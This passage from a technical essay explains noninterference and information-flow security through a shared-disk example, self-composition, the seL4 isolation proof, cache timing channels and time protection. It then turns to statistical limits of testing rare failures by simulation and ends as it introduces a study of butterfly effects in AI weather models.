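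Rushby also proves the converse, that every secure machine has some definition of "looks the same" that meets all three conditions. So if a condition fails, either the machine leaks or the prover has chosen the wrong definition.

### Two users and one disk

Suppose Ann and Ben share a disk with ten blocks. Each has one file, and can add a block to it, remove a block from it, or ask how much of the disk is free. Trying to add a block when none is free returns an error. Neither user is supposed to affect what the other sees. The machine's state consists of the sizes of the two files, which both start at zero.

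Ann's commands write only to Ann's file, so a footprint proof shows that she never changes Ben's file. She still interferes with Ben, because her actions can change the answers he gets. If Ann adds four blocks and Ben then asks for the free space, the answer is six, but it would be ten if her actions were deleted from the history.

Someone trying to prove the machine secure would probably begin by treating two states as the same to Ben if his file is the same size in both. Local respect then holds, since Ann can't change his file. But Ben could have three blocks in both states while Ann has none in the first and seven in the second. These states count as the same to Ben, yet the free space is seven blocks in the first and zero in the second, so output consistency fails. Step consistency also fails, because if Ben tries to add a block, his file grows to four blocks in the first state and stays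 at three in the second.

The natural fix is to count two states as looking the same to Ben only if they also have the same free space. The first two conditions then hold, but local respect fails because Ann changes the free space whenever she adds a block. A better definition can't remove this failure, because the machine does leak information about Ann's actions to Ben.

Separate quotas fix the machine itself. Each user gets five blocks, and the machine's answer to Ben's question depends only on how many of his own five are free.

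| Machine | States look the same to Ben when these match | Output consistency | Step consistency | Local respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared disk | Size of Ben's file | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Shared disk | Size of Ben's file, free space | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Separate quotas | Size of Ben's file | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Some fixes that would waste less space don't work. If the machine doesn't report the free space, Ben can still measure it by adding blocks until he gets an error. Quotas of eight blocks each would also leak information, because the disk has only ten. Once Ann has filled her eight, Ben gets an error on his third. The machine therefore has to reserve five blocks for each of them, and if Ann uses only one of hers, the other four stay empty even if Ben needs them.

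Rushby also relates noninterference to ordinary access permissions, using a list of who can alter and who can observe each storage location. If the machine enforces this list, and there is no location that Ann can alter and Ben can observe, then Ann does not interfere with Ben. On the shared disk, Ann can alter the counter of free blocks and Ben can observe it. An auditor who lists only files would miss the counter, and so would a proof based on the auditor's list. According to Rushby, an influential early model by Bell and La Padula similarly left its own permission tables out of the objects it protected, and two of its standard operations leaked information through those tables.

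### A leak through a branch

A program can give away a secret without ever copying it. Suppose `secret` is either 0 or 1, and everybody can read `public` when the program ends:

```
public = 0
if secret == 1: public = 1
```

The program stores only constants in `public`, but `public` ends up equal to `secret` because the value of `secret` determines whether the assignment runs.

This makes the leak hard to detect by watching the program run. Suppose a monitor marks `public` as secret whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret. The monitor adds the mark when `secret` is 1, but when `secret` is 0, the assignment never runs and `public` stays unmarked. Anyone may then read the 0 in `public` and learn that `secret` is 0.

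The usual remedy is to examine the program's code before running it. Under information-flow control, a checker labels each variable public or secret and rejects any assignment to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret one. The assignment above breaks that rule whether or not it would run.

### Why a single run can't settle it

Suppose the two-line program runs with `secret` set to 1 and `public` ends at 1. A harmless program that always stores 1 would end the same way, so neither this run nor any other single run can show whether the program leaks the secret. Two runs, one with each value of the secret, can reveal the leak.

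*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds a general theory on this difference. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, and a single run that violates it shows that the system lacks it. Noninterference is a condition on the whole set of runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which others are possible. Clarkson and Schneider call such conditions hyperproperties. Some don't concern secrecy, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs, which allows a slow run if enough of the others are fast.

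One proposed limit on the clean-up script, the ban on writing outside the build folder, is a trace property, so a guard can watch the script and stop it at the first forbidden write. The other, the equation that compares the script with the null action, involves two runs, except on an idle machine, where the files' starting contents can replace the second run. A guard that sees only one run can't enforce noninterference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter property that implies it.

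Hyperproperties also cause problems for a common way of developing software, in which engineers prove something about a loose design and then fill in the details. If the finished program does only things that the design allowed, every trace property of the design carries over, but noninterference may not. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and whose design doesn't specify which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. A program that always outputs the secret bit does only what this design permits, yet it leaks the secret. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* describes this as a general difficulty with developing secure systems step by step.

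One way around this problem is to forbid a design from leaving open any detail that an observer could see. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues do this in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* by defining noninterference to require that what a party sees be fully determined by what it is allowed to know. Clarkson and Schneider's loose design would fail this test, and a design that passes keeps the property when engineers fill in the remaining details. The drawback is that the prover has to settle details that a designer would have liked to leave open, such as how the system chooses which program runs next. If it runs Ben's program only when Ann's is idle, Ben can tell when Ann is busy.

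### Turning two runs into one program

Most proof tools deal with single runs. Self-composition gets round this by putting two copies of the program into one. For the leaking program, the combined version is:

```
public1 = 0
if secret1 == 1: public1 = 1
public2 = 0
if secret2 == 1: public2 = 1
assert public1 == public2
```

The last line is a claim about a single run of the combined program, so an ordinary prover can handle it. Here the proof fails, and the prover reports a counterexample in which `secret1` is 0 and `secret2` is 1. If the program also has public inputs, the prover assumes both copies receive the same ones but lets the secrets differ.

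Clarkson and Schneider show that this kind of reduction works for any condition whose violations can be exhibited with a fixed number of runs, which is two for noninterference in a deterministic program. Their paper describes a related construction that combines the states of several systems, so that one run of the product contains a run of each system. Rushby's argument with the two machines is similar. "Looks the same to *u*" is a relation between the two copies, and the unwinding conditions ensure that no step breaks it.

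The drawback is that the prover now has to consider pairs of paths, and a program with 1,000 possible paths has up to a million pairs. The prover has much less work when the two copies run in step, because for long stretches it can show that they are doing the same thing without working out what that is.

### Allowing some effects

Plain noninterference is too strict for many useful systems. A clean-up script, for example, is often meant to free disk space for other programs. A backup that succeeded because of that space would fail if the script were deleted from the history, so the script interferes with the backup. Rushby calls the standard definition "too draconian" for systems in which one part may influence another by an approved route.

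His main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Messages arrive at a part called Red and leave through another called Black. The body of each message must go through an encryption unit, but the address takes a bypass because the network has to read it. The policy is that Red may affect Black only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Plain noninterference can't express this. It can forbid Red from interfering with Black, but then Black's output would have to stay the same even if every incoming message were deleted, so the device would be useless. If it allows Red to interfere with Black, the device could send messages out unencrypted.

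Rushby, following Haigh and Young, solves this by deleting fewer actions. The comparison keeps one of Red's actions if the encryption unit or the bypass acts between that action and Black's observation, since either could have passed its effect on to Black. Otherwise, the comparison omits the action, and what Black observes must stay the same. Security researchers call this intransitive noninterference, because Red may affect the encryption unit and the encryption unit may affect Black, but Red may not affect Black directly.

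The details were easy to get wrong. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such policies was incorrect, as they recognised in their next paper. Haigh and Young had the right definition, but Rushby argues that their unwinding theorem is false. Because of these errors, he had a computer check the proof of his own theorem.

The relaxed definition restricts only the route that information takes. A bypass that forwarded whole messages would satisfy it, and Rushby notes that specifying what the two components do is a separate problem. For the clean-up script, a policy of this kind would let the script affect the backup only through the free-space counter. The programmer would still have to decide whether the backup should run when space appears.

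A second way to relax noninterference is to specify what information a program may release. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess is right, so it can't satisfy plain noninterference. The weaker requirement is that if two possible passwords give the same answer to a guess, everything the guesser sees must be the same for both. In self-composition, the proof also assumes that the passwords in the two copies give the same answer. Even if a program meets this requirement, someone who can guess without limit will eventually find the password through permitted answers.

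We can also calculate an upper limit on the leak. If a deterministic program can produce *n* different outputs as the secret varies, one run reveals at most log₂ *n* bits about the secret. On the shared disk, with Ben's file empty, the free space can take 11 values, so one answer reveals at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits about Ann's file. If the machine reported only whether more than half the disk was free, the limit would be one bit per answer. Ann could still send Ben a longer message by filling and emptying her file while he kept asking.

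Counting bits is a reasonable way to measure lost secrecy when all secrets are about equally valuable, but it works poorly for harm from side effects, because a single bit, such as whether last night's backup succeeded, can matter a great deal.

### Safe programs that fail the check

Here is a program that reveals nothing:

```
if secret == 1: public = 7
else: public = 7
```

A label-based checker rejects the program because it assigns a value to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Self-composition accepts it because `public1` and `public2` are both 7 on all four pairs of paths. Checking labels is quick and needs little human help, but it gives more false alarms than self-composition. Self-composition takes more work, and the prover may run out of time on a large program.

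A checker raises more false alarms when it chains possible flows together. Suppose Ann's program writes to a log, a backup program reads the log, and Ben reads the backups. The checker reports a flow from Ann to Ben even if the backup program always skips Ann's entries. Goguen and Meseguer complained in 1982 that this kind of analysis left its users to examine many cases that could not occur.

No automatic checker for general programs can be both sound and free of false alarms. Suppose a program *Q* does not use the secret, and we add a final line that copies the secret into `public`. The new program leaks the secret exactly when *Q* finishes, because the last line runs only then. A checker that always gave the right answer could therefore decide whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Every sound checker must therefore reject some harmless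 programs or leave some questions unanswered.

When a checker rejects safe code, people rewrite the code until it passes, supply parts of the proof by hand, or give something up. Ann and Ben gave up sharing spare blocks. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues found no leaks that required changes to their kernel's code, but they had to forbid several of its features between isolated programs. Designers who apply information-flow control to AI agents face the same tradeoff, because an agent that may never let untrusted text influence an action will also refuse some safe tasks.

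## What it took to prove isolation in an operating system kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. It determines which program runs next and what memory each program may use, and it carries messages between programs. Programs request these services through system calls. A mistake in the kernel may let one program read or overwrite another's data, however carefully both programs were written.

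seL4 is a microkernel, which does only these basic jobs and leaves the rest, such as most device drivers, to ordinary programs. In 2013 Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference (one party's actions make no difference to what another can observe) for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement it. The closest earlier proof, for a commercial system called INTEGRITY-178B, was about a hand-written model of that system, and only an informal argument connected the model to the code.

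When a machine running seL4 starts, the first program has complete authority. It sorts all later programs into partitions and gives each partition its capabilities. A capability is a token that lets its holder use one object, such as a page of memory, in specified ways. Programs can't forge capabilities. The first program then destroys itself, and the proof applies from that moment.

Murray and colleagues assume that all the remaining programs are malicious and work together. These programs know the system's code and configuration, and they may run any instructions and make any system calls, but they don't know the contents of partitions they aren't allowed to read. Murray and colleagues make much more favorable assumptions about the machine, namely that it has a single processor, its hardware is trustworthy and nobody can tamper with it.

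### What the theorem excludes

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a partition. Ben may read one page of Ann's memory, and Ann may send Ben notifications, so information may flow from Ann to Ben but not from Ben to Ann.

Rushby's definition compares a run with one in which Ben's actions are deleted, and requires that Ann see no difference. That doesn't suit seL4, where the partitions take turns on a fixed schedule that everyone may know, and Ben's turn comes round whether or not he has anything to do. Murray and colleagues therefore keep the turns and vary the contents of Ben's partition. They proved that if any two reachable states agree on Ann's partition, on the scheduler's records and on every partition that may send Ann information, then Ann's partition has the same contents after any equal number of steps from each. The two states may differ in everything else, including Ben's data and programs.

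As in Rushby's unwinding, the proof considers one step at a time. If the running partition is not allowed to affect the observer, the proof only has to show that the kernel changes nothing in the observer's partition. This property followed from an earlier seL4 proof, which had taken 10 person-months.

The harder case is when the running partition may affect the observer, or is the observer. The kernel must then reveal only what the observer is allowed to know. To deliver Ann's notification, for example, the kernel has to check whether one of Ben's programs is waiting for it. If the system call behaved differently when someone was waiting, Ann would learn something about Ben. The team had to check every state the delivery point could be in and show that Ann sees the same effects in each. These proofs were among the project's most difficult.

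### Working from a simpler description

The team proved all this about an abstract specification, a 4,970-line description of what the kernel does, rather than directly about the C code. The specification is written for Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. A proof completed in 2009 had already established that the C code refines this specification, meaning that the code does only what the specification allows.

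Like Clarkson and Schneider's loose design, this specification left open some choices that a program could observe. The C code made these choices using data that the specification didn't contain, so each choice was a possible leak. The team added the missing data, then repaired the earlier proofs that depended on the specification.

The 2009 correctness proof took around 25 person-years. The information-flow work took about 51 person-months over 21 months: 2 to add the scheduler with fixed turns, 23 to remove choices from the specification and 26 for the security proofs. Murray and colleagues estimate that proving security directly on the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years, or 300 person-months. That is nearly 12 times the effort of the security proofs alone, or about 6 times the effort of all the information-flow work. They put the saving at about tenfold, which was possible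 only because the correctness proof already existed.

### What the team had to forbid

The team changed the scheduler and made only one minor change to the rest of the C code. They dealt with most of the remaining problems by restricting how people may set up the system.

Many devices, such as network cards, can use direct memory access to write to memory without going through the processor's checks. A faulty or malicious device could use it to overwrite the kernel, so the proof assumes that no device does this. Partitions also must not receive interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention, because the kernel doesn't keep one partition's interrupts separate from another's. Device drivers have to keep checking their devices instead.

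Some forms of communication, such as synchronous messages, are unsuitable for a one-way channel. The sender of a synchronous message waits until the receiver is ready, so information about the receiver's timing flows back to the sender. The policy therefore has to allow for information flowing in both directions between two partitions connected in this way.

Deletion caused a problem that people who had worked on seL4 for years had not explicitly considered. The kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it, so the effect of Ann deleting hers depends on whether Ben still has one. The remedy is to make a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary and put it where no program can reach it, so that Ann's copy is never the last.

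Murray and colleagues write that, apart from the changes to the code, their proof "makes seL4 no more secure than it was to begin with". The proof provides evidence of that security and a precise account of the configurations the evidence applies to.

### The remaining assumptions

The 2013 proof assumed that the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions), the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. Later work has removed some of these assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and the project's overview of its proofs describe the current position.

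| Assumption in 2013 | Position now |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker are correct | On supported configurations, an automatic tool checks their output |
| The first program sets up the partitions correctly | On supported configurations, a verified program can do this |
| The assembly code is correct | Still assumed (about 340 lines on Arm processors) |
| The boot code is correct | Still assumed (about 1,200 lines) |
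| The hardware matches the model | Still assumed |
| No device misuses direct memory access | Still assumed, unless someone verifies the device's driver |

A reviewer can start by checking whether a particular machine meets each condition, instead of searching the whole kernel for mistakes that might cause a leak.

Faults have also tended to turn up where the list suggests. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In that time, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

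### The specification and the manual

Programmers who use seL4 read its reference manual, which describes each system call in English. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* points out that the existing proofs show that the code matches the abstract specification, but not that the specification matches the manual.

The gap matters to anyone who wants to verify a program that runs on seL4. One group verified the main message loop of a library called Microkit, but had to assume unproved properties of the system calls it uses. One of these calls, `Recv`, waits for a signal from another program. The library's proof depends on what is true when `Recv` returns and on what the kernel has left unchanged. This is the frame problem again, and the wait makes it harder, because other programs may make any number of system calls before the signal arrives and the proof has to cover all of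 them. In July 2026 Sison reported that such proofs were almost complete for a few cases.

### Learning from delays

A larger gap is that the proof can't rule out leaks through timing, because the approach used to verify seL4 "has no concept of time", as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) puts it. Murray and colleagues already knew of one such leak. The kernel doesn't respond to interrupts during most of its work, so a partition can make a system call just before its turn ends and make the next partition start late.

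Processor caches provide another side channel. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose Ann and Ben are now in fully isolated partitions that share a processor. Ben reads enough of his own data to fill the cache. During Ann's turn, her program's data replaces some of his in the cache. On his next turn, Ben reads his data again and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache Ann's program used, which can depend on her secrets.

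Neither Ann nor Ben has touched the other's memory. Ben learns about Ann because they compete for something finite, as they did on the shared disk. The disk's free space was part of the model, so the proof of noninterference failed there. But seL4's model contains no cache, so two situations that differ only in what the cache holds are the same state in the model, and the proof succeeds.

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, measured how much can leak in this way. In one test, they separated the two programs' own data in the cache but let both programs use the same copy of the kernel. One program, the sender, either made one of three system calls or did nothing, and the other, the receiver, looked for traces of the kernel's code in the cache. This channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, which is enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in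 about two thirds of a second.

The sender in that test leaked data deliberately, but data can also leak from a program that isn't trying to send it. In another test, a spy program monitored the cache while the encryption program GnuPG decrypted a file on a different processor core. It could detect each time GnuPG performed a certain multiplication step. Long gaps between the steps corresponded to ones in the secret key, and short gaps to zeros.

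### Dividing, flushing and padding

Ge and colleagues' remedy is called time protection. Where possible, the kernel divides a cache so that each partition has its own share, much as separate quotas fixed the shared disk. It can do this by choosing which memory to give each partition, because an item's address determines where in the cache it can go. Pages of memory that compete for the same part of the cache have the same "colour". The number of colours is

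colours = *S* / (*w* × *P*)

where *S* is the size of the cache, *w* is the number of places available for each address and *P* is the size of a page. The Intel processor in the tests had a second-level cache of 256 KB with 8 places per address. With the usual 4 KB pages, this gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours, so the kernel can give four to Ann and four to Ben. The first-level data cache is only 32 KB, also with 8 places, which gives a single colour and nothing to divide.

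The kernel therefore flushes the small caches, and other hardware that stores traces of a program's activity, whenever it switches partitions. But flushing takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, because the processor has to copy the changes back to memory. On an Arm processor, a sender could transmit 1.4 bits per switch by varying that delay. So the kernel also pads the switch by waiting until the longest possible flush would have finished. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel, which reduced the leak from 0.79 bits to 0.0006.

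The overhead is fairly modest. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds on the Intel machine, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, whereas emptying every cache took 271 microseconds. Fixed turns are probably a bigger drawback. Heiser, Murray and Klein note in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* that when one partition is idle, another can't use the spare time.

Common processors don't give the kernel enough control. Intel's had no instruction for emptying only the first-level caches, so Ge and colleagues had to push out the old contents by reading through a buffer of the right size. Even with all their defences in place, about 0.05 bits per measurement leaked through the second-level cache. Most of this leak disappeared when they turned off the prefetcher, which fetches data early when it predicts a program will need it. In 2020 Heiser and colleagues concluded that complete time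 protection was impossible on any existing processor.

A processor's instruction set is a kind of contract with the people who write software. It specifies what each instruction computes but not how long that takes, which leaves manufacturers free to make chips faster. In *No Security Without Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018) called for a new contract that would require processors to let software divide or reset everything in them that can affect timing.

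Researchers at ETH Zurich have since added the missing features to an open-source processor based on RISC-V, a freely available instruction set. One new instruction, `fence.t`, resets all the hardware state within a processor core and waits until a set time. It adds about 0.4% to the core's circuitry. The seL4 proof will have to assume that `fence.t` works. A company called PlanV will verify the instruction's implementation, according to *Time Protection*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work.

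### Proving something about time without measuring it

Nobody has a usable formal model of how long each instruction takes on a modern processor. Heiser and colleagues found a way to do without one. They treat the time that a step takes as some fixed but unknown function of the hardware's state:

*time* = *f*(*state*)

If everything that can affect Ben's timing is in the same state at the start of his turn, no matter what Ann has done, then *f* gives the same result, and the proof doesn't require knowing what *f* is. This turns a question about time into one about stored data, which existing methods can handle. The argument relies on the model including every piece of hardware state that affects timing.

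In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) proved, roughly, that if a kernel already keeps its partitions' data apart, touches only the current partition's share of memory while working for it, and flushes and pads correctly at each switch, then the hardware state that affects timing doesn't leak either. They couldn't predict the order in which a processor reads and writes memory, so they allowed for every possible order.

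Buckley and colleagues found a mistake in the original remedy. The copies of the kernel still shared a little data, and Ge and colleagues had the kernel read all of it at every switch so that the cache would always end up in the same condition. It might not, because the result depends on which items the cache throws out to make room, and manufacturers generally don't publish that rule. Tests in 2025 then found a leak when the same method was used on a large buffer of shared memory. Measurement had missed the flaw for years because, as Ge and colleagues themselves say, samples can never prove that a leak does not exist.

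As of September 2026, nobody had yet proved that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions. According to *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), the first plan was to have the abstract specification record every address that the kernel touches. But then even reading memory changed the record, and many existing proofs relied on reading having no effect. On a real processor, reading memory does have an effect, which is how caches leak. After a round of repairs, more than 685 breakages remained in the proofs. The new plan is to fix the permitted addresses in advance and prove that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside them. That proof was in progress for the abstract specification, with the C code to follow.

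This applies only to partitions that never communicate. If Ann may send data to Ben through shared memory, Ben's reads can push Ann's data out of the cache, and she can detect the delay. Information can then also flow from Ben to Ann through a channel meant to be one-way. Copying the data between separate areas prevents this, but adds 19 to 34% overhead per page.

A finished proof would still leave out some ways information can leak. Programs on different cores can signal to each other by varying how heavily they use the connection to memory, and Heiser and colleagues exclude this because current hardware can't divide that connection's capacity precisely enough. Buckley and colleagues also exclude heat, power consumption and sound.

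Anyone certifying that an action has no effect therefore needs to list the limited resources it shares with other programs, as well as the data it writes. For the clean-up script, these resources include disk space, disk time and the processor's caches. For each one, the certifier can reserve a share, reset the resource afterwards, or state explicitly that the effect on it doesn't matter. A log entry that arrives three milliseconds late is harmless on most web servers, but on a machine that handles encryption keys, a far shorter delay can reveal a key.

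## Predicting consequences by simulation

You can observe an effect without understanding how it comes about. Ge and colleagues measured leaks through processor caches without a model of the processor's timing. Simulation applies the same idea to an action that hasn't happened yet. The tester chooses a simulator, the starting states, the period to cover and a test for harm, then simulates the action and the null action (doing nothing) in pairs and compares the results.

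### Setting up the comparison

An exact copy of the system is the best simulator where one is available. Files are easy to copy, but nobody can make an exact copy of a bank's servers, a patient or a busy road. If the system obeys known equations, as the atmosphere does, a program can calculate its future from them. Otherwise the tester may have to use a world model, which learns from records of past events to predict an action's consequences.

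World models for cars and robots often make their predictions as video. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that take the current camera images and a condition, such as a written instruction or a map, and generate what the cameras would see next. The driving models in the review generate 6 to 129 frames.

A physics simulator can come with a statement of the assumptions under which it is valid. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned simulator depends on its training data and on how well it generalises from them. These are much harder for a reviewer to inspect than stated assumptions.

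For a script that will run every night on many machines, the tester needs a random sample of the starting states it will encounter. Trying deliberately awkward states, such as an empty variable, is also useful because it exposes bugs quickly. But only the random sample can show how often the script will fail, so the tester should count the two kinds of run separately.

Simulating a longer period catches more delayed effects. But Wang and colleagues note that a world model's errors can build up over a rollout, so its predictions for the end of a long period may be unreliable.

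The test for harm has to be a program if there are thousands of rollouts to check. For the clean-up script, it could compare all files outside the build folder before and after the script runs. That test would pass a rollout in which the script took the website down without changing those files, so a tester who cares about the website has to add a program that requests its pages.

### Using the same random numbers in both runs

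Suppose the programmer wants to know whether the clean-up script slows a web server enough to make visitors' requests fail. In a simulation of one busy hour, visitors arrive at random and about 200 requests fail, with a standard deviation of 20. The script's true effect is to add 2 failures.

If the run with the script and the run without it use different random numbers, the variance of the difference between them is 20² + 20² = 800. The standard deviation is therefore about 28, too large for one pair of runs to reveal an effect of 2. The tester would have to average about 3,200 pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.5.

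If both runs use the same random numbers, the same visitors arrive at the same moments whether or not the script runs, and most of the variation cancels. In general, for results *X* and *Y*,

variance of (*X* − *Y*) = variance of *X* + variance of *Y* − 2 × covariance of *X* and *Y*

If the correlation between the two runs is 0.99, the covariance is 396 and the variance of the difference is 8. About 32 pairs then give the same precision as 3,200 did before.

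Both runs also have to use the same random numbers for the same visitors. If the script takes a number from a list it shares with the visitors, every later visitor gets a different number than in the other run, and the runs diverge even if the script has no other effect. Giving each part of the simulation its own list prevents this.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig took the same precaution with GenCast, a weather model that starts each forecast from random noise. They kept the seed, the number that determines the noise, the same in every run, because fresh noise would have changed the forecasts far more than the tiny disturbance they were studying.

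An easy way to test the simulator is to run the null action twice with the same random numbers. The two runs should be identical. Any difference between them is simulator noise, which can hide smaller effects. Such differences occur in practice because graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, can give slightly different results from identical starting states.

In a chaotic system nearly every pair will end differently, so the tester should report both how many pairs differ and how much the action changes the probability of harm. In the earlier example with 101 bits, every pair differs but the probability hardly changes. Reporting both numbers lets people on either side of the dispute about butterfly effects use the one they care about.

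### What clean runs show

Suppose the script causes no harm in any of 1,000 independent runs. If its true failure rate is *p* per run, the probability of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
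| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

So if the script failed in 0.3% of runs or more, a tester would have at most a 5% chance of seeing 1,000 clean ones. (One failure among the 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.47%.)

An accident rate of 0.3% may be fine for a script that runs once on a laptop with a backup. If the script ran every night on a million customers' computers, that rate would allow 3,000 accidents a night. To support a claim of no more than one accident a year across all those computers, the tester would need about 1.1 billion clean runs.

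The formula assumes that the runs are independent. A thousand runs of a deterministic script from the same disk snapshot all give the same result, so they provide no more evidence than one run, and only about that snapshot. The formula also assumes that the tester chose the action before the runs began, which isn't true of an agent that searches many plans for one that passes.

Above all, the runs have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the conditions in which the program will operate. They add that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. If 2% of customers have replaced the build folder with a link and none of the test machines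 has one, even a million clean runs provide no evidence about what will happen to those customers. Valve's engineers had this problem when they couldn't reproduce the Steam bug.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some failures have to be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that a passenger aircraft system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This strictness is reasonable because a system that just meets the requirement still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

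In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. The average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester would wait 1.14 million years to see one with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

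Littlewood and Strigini get a similar answer by asking what a person should believe after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has already run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, you need to have seen a billion already, which takes about 114,000 years. The only alternative is to start with good reasons to think that failures are rare, and Littlewood and Strigini show that these reasons have to be very strong. Someone who wants to believe in a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000 must essentially have believed in them beforehand.

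Testers find the frequent bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No tester would find such a fault on one machine, but it would show up about 200 times a year across a million machines.

Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement with 23 bugs removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

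These figures are large partly because flight software handles about ten inputs a second, so a 10-hour flight contains 360,000 chances to fail. A system that acts rarely can tolerate a higher chance of failure per action. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They consider this optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone or something has to check each answer.

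Computing has become much cheaper since then. At one run per second, 3 billion runs take 95 years on one machine but only three and a half days on 10,000. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looked back at the problem and reported that very long simulated tests had become feasible, and that doubts about the testing equipment and the test for failure then mattered more. If a reviewer thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the test for harm cannot detect the harm in question, no number of clean runs can remove that doubt.

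### Making rare failures happen more often

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous states more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose `BUILD_DIR` is empty once in 10 million real runs. The tester makes it empty in half of the simulated runs and gives each accident a weight of 0.0000001/0.5 = 0.0000002. If 1,000 simulated runs produce 500 accidents, all with `BUILD_DIR` empty, the estimated rate is 500 × 0.0000002/1,000, or one in 10 million. With ordinary sampling, the tester would have needed many millions of runs to see one accident.

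The estimate is only as accurate as the figure of one in 10 million, which has to come from outside the simulation. The tester also has to know that empty variables are dangerous. If nobody has thought of links, the simulation won't include them any more often than before.

Splitting works for failures that approach gradually. Suppose a database is lost if the disk fills up. One rollout in 100 reaches 90% full, one in 100 of those reaches 99%, and one in 100 of those loses the database, so the overall rate is one in a million. The tester saves the state of each rollout that reaches 90%, makes many copies and continues them with fresh random numbers, then does the same at 99%. A few thousand short rollouts at each stage are enough for a rough estimate, compared with millions if every rollout started from the beginning.

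Many software failures come without such warning. In the script, `BUILD_DIR` is either empty or it isn't, and a run with nearly the right folder name is no closer to disaster than any other. Littlewood and Strigini make the more general point that software tends to fail on particular combinations of events that nobody had noticed, whereas a bridge fails when the load gets too heavy.

The tester can safely multiply the three rates in splitting because each one is measured among rollouts that have reached the previous stage. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is much riskier. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by different teams, that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program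 on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Two AI models checking the same action could easily do the same.

### Weather models that miss the butterfly effect

Even a perfectly representative sample can't reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out. A learned model can leave out effects and still be very accurate. If a typical command changes 2 of a machine's 10,000 files, a model that always predicts no change is correct for 99.98% of the files, but a check that relied on it would certify every script as having no effect.

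Selz and Craig found a less artificial case. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow quickly in storm clouds, spread outwards and affect weather across the planet after about two weeks. Selz and Craig tested whether this also happens in six AI weather models that forecast about as well as conventional ones: Pangu, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. For comparison, they ran ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of the atmosphere.

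Selz and Craig started every simulation from the weather of 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. They made five forecasts with each model, from slightly different starting states. Weather services routinely make such sets of forecasts, with differences about as large as their uncertainty about the current weather. Selz and Craig reduced the differences to 0.1% of their usual size, then measured how far each model's five forecasts of high-altitude winds diverged.

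They looked for six features that earlier work had shown to be typical of the butterfly effect. Some of the AI models behaved differently on GPUs than on ordinary processors (CPUs), so the columns below separate the two.

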